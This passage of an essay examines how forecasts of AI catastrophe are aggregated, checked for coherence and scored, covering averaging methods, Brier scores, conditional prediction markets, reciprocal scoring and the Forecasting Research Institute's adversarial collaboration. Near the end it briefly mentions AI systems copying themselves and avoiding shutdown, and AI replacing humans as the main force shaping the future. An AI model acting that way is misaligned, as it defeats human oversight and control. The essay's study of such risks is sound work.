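| First forecaster | 59% | 20% | 11.8% | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Second forecaster | 1% | 60% | 0.6% | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Mean | 30% | 40% | 6.2% | 60% | 15% | 10% |

Both forecasters' joint probabilities rise, and so does their mean. But multiplying the mean risks by the mean arrival probabilities still gives 12% and 9%. The second forecaster's 60% counts as much toward the mean risk for 2030 as the first's 20%, even though the second forecaster thinks AGI by 2030 is nearly impossible.

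Medians have a similar problem. A comment on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* points out that the median forecast of the time between two AI milestones need not equal the gap between their median dates, even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people expect a weak AGI in 2027, 2029 and 2035, and a general one in 2037, 2030 and 2036 respectively. The median dates, 2029 and 2036, are seven years apart, but the median gap is one year.

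The geometric mean of odds, which Samotsvety used, also fails to keep the numbers consistent. For the forecasters who answered 80% and 10% for AGI by 2070, it gives 40% for AGI, 18.7% for the risk of catastrophe given AGI and 5.5% for the joint probability, although 40% × 18.7% is about 7.5%. One solution is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescale the results to add up to 100%. This gives 6.7% for AGI with a catastrophe, 29.4% for AGI without one and 63.9% for no AGI. The risk given AGI is still about 18.7% (6.7/36.1). The overall risk of 6.7% is a third of the 20.25% from plain averages, because the second forecaster's 0.5% pulls the geometric mean down sharply.

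Samotsvety also dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question. These may have come from different people for different questions, so its figures for arrival and for risk may describe slightly different groups. Publishing each member's answers together, without names, would let readers do their own calculations.

### Does removing incoherence improve forecasts?

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower total score whatever happens. For example, the forecaster who gave joint probabilities of 12% and 9% could replace both with 10.5%.

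| What happens | Total score for 12% and 9% | Total score for 10.5% twice |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe from AGI that arrives by 2043 | 0.02250 | 0.02205 |
| AGI arrives between 2030 and 2043, and a catastrophe follows | 0.84250 | 0.81205 |
| AGI arrives by 2030, and a catastrophe follows | 1.60250 | 1.60205 |

The gain is tiny in the first and last rows. The gain would be just as certain if the true risk were 1% or 60%, so the theorem does not show that 10.5% is close to the true risk.

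In experiments, too, making people's probabilities coherent has tended to make them more accurate. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* reports better Brier scores after an algorithm removed the contradictions within each judge's answers. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* found that making judgments coherent always improved their accuracy in its experiment, and that more coherent judges were more accurate even before any adjustment. In both studies the researchers adjusted the numbers, so the results don't show what people would do if they saw their own contradictions.

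Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, asked novices, occasional players and experts about the probabilities of poker hands. More coherent people were more accurate, and so were more coherent groups. But poker has known odds, and anyone who understands them will give answers that are both coherent and accurate. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that making someone more coherent would make them more accurate about AI.

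Training helps people. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training in common errors of judgement improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* found that teaching analysts how to organise information helped. Both studies taught general methods, so pointing out a contradiction in someone's own answers might work better or worse.

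Attempts to improve AI forecasts by removing contradictions have had mixed results. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), a program looked for bets that would profit from a model's contradictions and changed the forecasts to remove the profit. The forecasts became more consistent on the rule the program had used, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. FutureSearch's repairs improved the scores of all nine forecasting programs it tested, four of them by a statistically significant amount, but the largest improvement in Brier score was only about 0.003.

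FutureSearch had an AI model read related forecasts and revise those that didn't make sense together, such as the ones about Austria, while the earlier program repaired forecasts only by enforcing rules of probability. This may explain the different results. If so, a forecaster should reconsider her own beliefs instead of letting software average 12% and 9%.

Hickman (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization*, treats contradictions between a forecaster's answers as information. In her example, an expert first gives an event a 10% probability. The expert then estimates the probability of a related event, and how likely the original event would be if the related one did or didn't happen. These later answers imply a 13% probability for the original event. Hickman thinks the change shows that the related event is worth thinking about, so her measure of a question's usefulness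 doesn't force the numbers to agree. An organiser who asks for an overall risk first and for risks by arrival date afterwards could likewise record both the stated total and the total implied by the later answers, then ask which one the forecaster prefers and why.

Asking all the questions together may prevent many contradictions. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that asking an AI model about a full set of related events in a single query reduced incoherence almost to the level that rounding alone would cause. Averaging repeated answers helped only modestly. A survey could put every cutoff on one screen, but the forecaster might then calculate the last few numbers to fit the rest, and the organiser could not tell which dates she had really considered.

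Some researchers exclude people who give incoherent answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, dropped 72 of their 1,479 participants because they gave logically impossible answers to at least two questions about topics such as the weather and oil prices. An AI survey that did this would exclude anyone who misread "by 2043", even if their beliefs were sensible.

FutureSearch proposes using consistency to choose which forecasting programs to trust on questions that won't resolve for decades. Among its nine programs, the rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.85. But the test questions resolved within weeks or months, and nobody can yet check whether the pattern holds for questions about 2070. FutureSearch also notes that a program could be perfectly consistent but useless if it answered 50% to every question.

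### When there is an outcome to score

Organisers normally void a conditional question if the condition fails, so forecasts for at most one of Lifland's five arrival periods could be scored. Forecasters therefore have little reason to think hard about unlikely periods. If a period has a 1% chance of containing AGI's arrival, a careless answer worsens a forecaster's expected score by only a hundredth as much as it would if the condition were certain to hold.

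Even the forecast for the period in which AGI arrives can be scored on only one outcome. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose AGI arrives by 2070 and no catastrophe follows. Beckstead put the risk at 15%, which implies an 85% chance of that result, and Samotsvety put it at 38%, which implies 62%. Someone who had thought the two views equally credible should then give Beckstead's a probability of only about 58%.

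A question with no outcome deadline has no date on which it can resolve as no. Metaculus avoids this by resolving its arrival-time question in 2125, but such a distant date weakens the incentive to answer carefully. At 4% interest, a $100 prize paid in 2125 is worth about $2 today. The question by will_aldred about extinction within five years of AGI resolves much earlier, on January 1, 2036. That allows the full five years only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. Metaculus' current median arrival date is November 2030, which implies a nearly even chance that AGI arrives too late.

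A forecast of human extinction can be scored only if people survive. A forecaster who believes the risk is 38% and says so then gets a Brier score of 0.144. If she says 0% instead, she gets a perfect score of 0. Anyone who cares only about the score should therefore answer 0%, however worried they are. The same may apply to a permanent dictatorship or an AI takeover that leaves some people alive, since whoever is in control may not care about scoring forecasts of AI risk. LEAP's question about an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population mostly avoids this problem.

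### Conditional prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price estimates the event's probability. A conditional market on the risk of catastrophe given AGI by 2030 would cancel every trade and return the money if AGI didn't arrive by then. If AGI did arrive, each contract would pay $1 if a catastrophe happened before a set deadline and nothing otherwise. Ignoring the problem that no one could collect after extinction, a trader who puts this conditional risk at 10% should be willing to buy below 10 cents and sell above it, whatever she thinks the chance of AGI by 2030 is.

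In practice, traders have less reason to correct a wrong price when the condition is unlikely. Suppose AGI by 2030 has a 5% chance, and the contract trades at 20 cents. A trader who believes the risk is 10% can sell at 20 cents, but she has to set aside another 80 cents to cover a possible payout. She expects to make 10 cents if AGI arrives and nothing if it doesn't, an average of half a cent. A savings account would pay more on her 80 cents within a few months. She probably won't trade, so the price can stay wrong for years. If AGI by 2030 had a 90% chance, the same trade would be worth 9 cents.

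A market could instead offer separate contracts on "AGI by 2030" and "AGI by 2030, followed by a catastrophe", and divide the second price by the first. With prices of 5 cents and 1 cent, the implied risk is 20%. If prices move in steps of 1 cent, the smallest possible rise in the second price would raise that risk to 40%.

Extinction distorts both designs, because people who bet against it get paid in every outcome where money is still useful. A seller can profit from extinction contracts at any price above zero, so a low price is weak evidence of what traders believe.

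Prices in conditional prediction markets, like forecasters' answers, also reflect what people would learn from the condition being met. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could still predict more COVID-19 deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to require masks when the disease is severe. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes this problem as an argument against such markets.

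Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to suppose that a policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same for now. They warn that even a one-year wait would complicate the answers, because forecasters would have to consider every way the world might change during that year. Assuming immediate effect could work for a treaty signed tomorrow, but it doesn't work for AGI in 2045, because that is almost two decades away.

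### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring works without a known outcome. An organiser splits people with good track records into two groups and pays each person according to how closely her answer matches the other group's median. If she expects the other group to try to answer accurately, her best way to match them is to do the same.

Karger and colleagues illustrate how rewarding agreement could go wrong with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win only if all three agree. They win by agreeing on zero just as they do by agreeing on 500 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they have to do it too in order to win.

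To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked an online sample ten questions about what would happen by June 30, 2021, less than a month later. The questions covered COVID-19 cases, the weather, the stock market and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group could win a prize for accuracy, the second for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The table shows each group's typical error, with lower numbers meaning greater accuracy.

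| Prize for | People | Error, main forecast | Error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (lottery) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People paid to match superforecasters did as well as people paid for accuracy on the main forecasts and slightly worse on the full range. They did better than the lottery group on both. The researchers then had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predict each other's estimates of COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams' answers converged, and the researchers think the resulting advice holds up in hindsight, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies that governments didn't adopt.

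The method requires forecasters to expect that everyone who works hard enough will reach much the same answer. That's reasonable for oil prices in three weeks, but not for AI risk, where Samotsvety members' estimates ranged from 4% to 98% after weeks of discussion. If the organisers of the 2022 tournament had paid superforecasters to match the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100, the superforecasters should have answered about 3% instead of their own 0.38%. The organisers would have learned how well the superforecasters understood the experts, but not which group was right.

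Karger and colleagues recommend large teams so that the other group is less likely to miss evidence that a forecaster finds. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the same article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Large teams don't help someone whose unusual answer comes from an unusual judgement. She can expect to lose money by reporting it, even if she is the only one who is right. To discourage friends on opposite teams from cheating, the researchers suggest keeping team membership secret and using more than two teams.

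*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) extends the method by scoring people on how well they predict others' views on which explanations are insightful, which questions are informative and which ways of reducing risk would work. These scores could give researchers quick feedback on their surveys, but they can't show whether the panel's shared view of the risk is correct.

### Indicators that resolve by 2030

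Forecasters can also predict nearer events that bear on the long-term risk. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such events through an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to understand why. The participants were 11 sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups searched for questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

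The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

The rules of probability help explain why the figure is so small. The risk after a warning sign can't exceed the risk beforehand divided by the probability of the sign. A sceptic at 0.12% who gives the sign a 10% chance can rise to at most 1.2% on seeing it, unless it changes her mind in ways she didn't anticipate. To rise to 20%, she must have given the sign at most a 0.6% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if people disagree a lot, probably no single question would be expected to reduce the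 gap much, because if such a question existed, they would already disagree less.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions tended to be about alignment research, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Both groups would learn something from whether METR or a similar organisation finds an AI with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Near-term economic effects mattered less, though people often discuss them.

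Hickman suggests that people who think in different terms should forecast on each other's lists of questions to see where they disagree. She and a colleague also tested whether AI could help find good questions. In a very small tournament, participants rated questions from a specially trained GPT-3.5 as more informative than those written by people.

Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive this century also explains little of the gap in risk estimates between the collaboration's two groups. The sceptics' median probability of AI that beats humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. Dividing each group's risk estimate by this probability gives rough conditional risks of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, assuming that a catastrophe requires such AI.

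They disagreed much more about what happens afterwards. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being, the median forecasts were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

Several good indicators together might close more of the gap between the groups, but the Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask how the questions were related, so nobody can add up their effects. Most of the questions resolve in 2030, and by then it will be clearer which group forecast the near term better. The institute leaves open how much that should count when judging the groups' estimates for 2100.
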